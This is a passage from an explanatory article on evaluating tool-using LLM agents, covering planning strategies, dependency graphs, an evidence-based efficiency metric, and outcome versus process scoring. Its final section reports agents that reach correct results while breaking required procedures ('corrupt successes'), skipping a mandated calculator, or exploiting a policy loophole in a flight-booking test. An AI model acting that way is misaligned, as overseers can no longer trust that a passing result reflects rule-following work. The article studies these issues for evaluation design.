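One reason may be that step-by-step agents sometimes got stuck. Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call on 36% of the questions in one database set when it planned step by step, and on none when it wrote complete plans. Writing out the rest of the plan may lead a model to try something else.

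These results suggest that an agent can often recover from an imperfect first plan, but they don't test plan scores directly, because Otani and colleagues didn't grade the plans. Their agent replanned only when a call failed or returned nothing valid. A flight search for the wrong date would return real flights, so it wouldn't trigger a new plan. The questions had definite answers and fairly stable data sources, and the researchers acknowledge that step-by-step planning may work better for exploratory tasks.

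### Keeping to the graph or going back

In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026) tested the effect of making an agent follow its dependency graph. A language model divided the work into sub-tasks and drew the graph. One agent could only retry its current sub-task or move forward along an arrow. Others could move from any sub-task to any other, using either new sub-tasks for each task or one general set for the whole benchmark. A ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, worked without explicit sub-tasks.

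All the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, partly because stronger models would have left less room for the workflow to make a difference. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Restricted | Free, new sub-tasks each time | Free, general sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 94.3% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 71.5% |
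| TextCraft, depth 4 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 15.2% | 36.4% |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| Finance-Agent | 12.4% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

The restricted agent never broke the order of its graph in the runs that Gharzeddine and Saab audited, yet it often failed. On ALFWorld, an agent may not know where an object is, so it helps if it can go back and search again. Dependencies matter more in TextCraft, where the agent makes items from recipes and needs the ingredients first, but the simple ReAct agent did best there and used fewer calls.

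The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of respecting dependencies, because a model generated the graphs and some arrows may have been wrong. The deepest TextCraft level also has only 11 tasks. Judging from the percentages, Finance-Agent has about 35 questions, so the best and worst methods differ by fewer than two questions per run.

Gharzeddine and Saab also switched the free agents to a random different sub-task at half of the decision points. With general sub-tasks, the agent kept 96% of its original success rate at TextCraft depth 2 and 94% at depth 3. With new sub-tasks for each task, it kept only 59% and 34%. Some agents can therefore finish a task even when diverted far from their intended sequence of sub-tasks, so the quality of that sequence may be a poor guide to the outcome.

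### Crediting calls that obtain evidence

Another approach is to score what each call contributed to a successful run. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, do this with TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks such as checking expense claims against receipts and a company's policy. Three people solved each task independently. The researchers combined the facts and intermediate results from these solutions into an evidence graph, and a program compares each tool result with it. Every call gets one of four labels:

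- An effective call is the first to obtain a piece of evidence, or makes it possible for a later call to do so. If an agent writes a script, runs it and reads a total from the output file, all three calls can earn credit.
- A repeat has the same tool and arguments as an earlier successful call.
- An error is a call that fails.
- A redundant call succeeds but neither obtains new evidence nor leads to any.

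The effective interaction rate (EIR) is the share of calls that are effective, averaged over the tasks a model solved. The arrows in the evidence graph don't affect the labels, so an agent can gather evidence in any order.

In the flight task, the run with needless calls would have four effective calls out of six, an EIR of 67%. The run with the guessed weather would have three out of three, or 100%, because agents don't have to obtain every item in the graph. EIR therefore detects needless calls but not missing lookups. The run with the wrong date would have no EIR because it failed.

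Liu, Tan and colleagues tested 27 models. These are results for five of them on the 43 strategy tasks, where an agent has to work out something the instructions don't state, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.

| Model | Accuracy | EIR | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 |
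| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro were equally accurate, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls, and a smaller share of them were effective. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest EIR of all 27 models, although it solved six fewer tasks than either of them. Its lead may partly reflect which tasks it solved, because EIR counts only the tasks a model solves, and harder tasks probably require more exploration.

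Comparing two models on tasks that both solved reduces this problem. In 19 of 22 pairs of models from the same company, the more accurate model had the higher EIR. More accurate models therefore often use calls more efficiently, but many of the pairs share a model, so they aren't 22 independent tests. The result also doesn't show that reducing needless calls would make a model more accurate.

Some labels may be wrong. Liu, Tan and colleagues describe a procedure for comparing them with human judgments but report no error rates. They also acknowledge that the graph may leave out useful exploration. On one geometry problem, Kimi-K3.1-Pro found the correct answer in 35 calls, but only eight counted as effective. Confirming a known fact with a second tool also earns no credit, even when a careful person would do the same.

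### Outcome scoring and process scoring

Outcome scoring checks only the result, so it can accept a route that nobody anticipated. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to use more flexible outcome checks instead of enforcing a rigid sequence of tools. But a good outcome can still fail a written test if the test's writers didn't foresee it. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on an Anthropic article, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the policy, which produced a better result for the user, though perhaps not for the airline.

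Outcome scoring can also hide bad conduct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but breaks the required procedure. It found that about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. For a Mistral model, the share was 76% on shop tasks and 78% on airline tasks.

How serious a violation is depends on which rule the agent broke. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 τ²-Bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, received full marks. In the wider set of 140 runs, 449 of the 723 violations involved writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which many customers would probably not mind. In 11 other cases, the agent did a sum itself when the rules required a calculator. This is more serious because a correct answer on one run doesn't make the method reliable.

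A developer can sometimes expose a lucky guess by varying the task, without scoring the process. If Rome is dry on 80% of days in May, an agent that always predicts dry weather will pass a single test 80% of the time. With ten independent dates, the chance that at least one forecast is wrong is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A failed run would show an error in the summary, and the trace would show that the agent never checked the weather.
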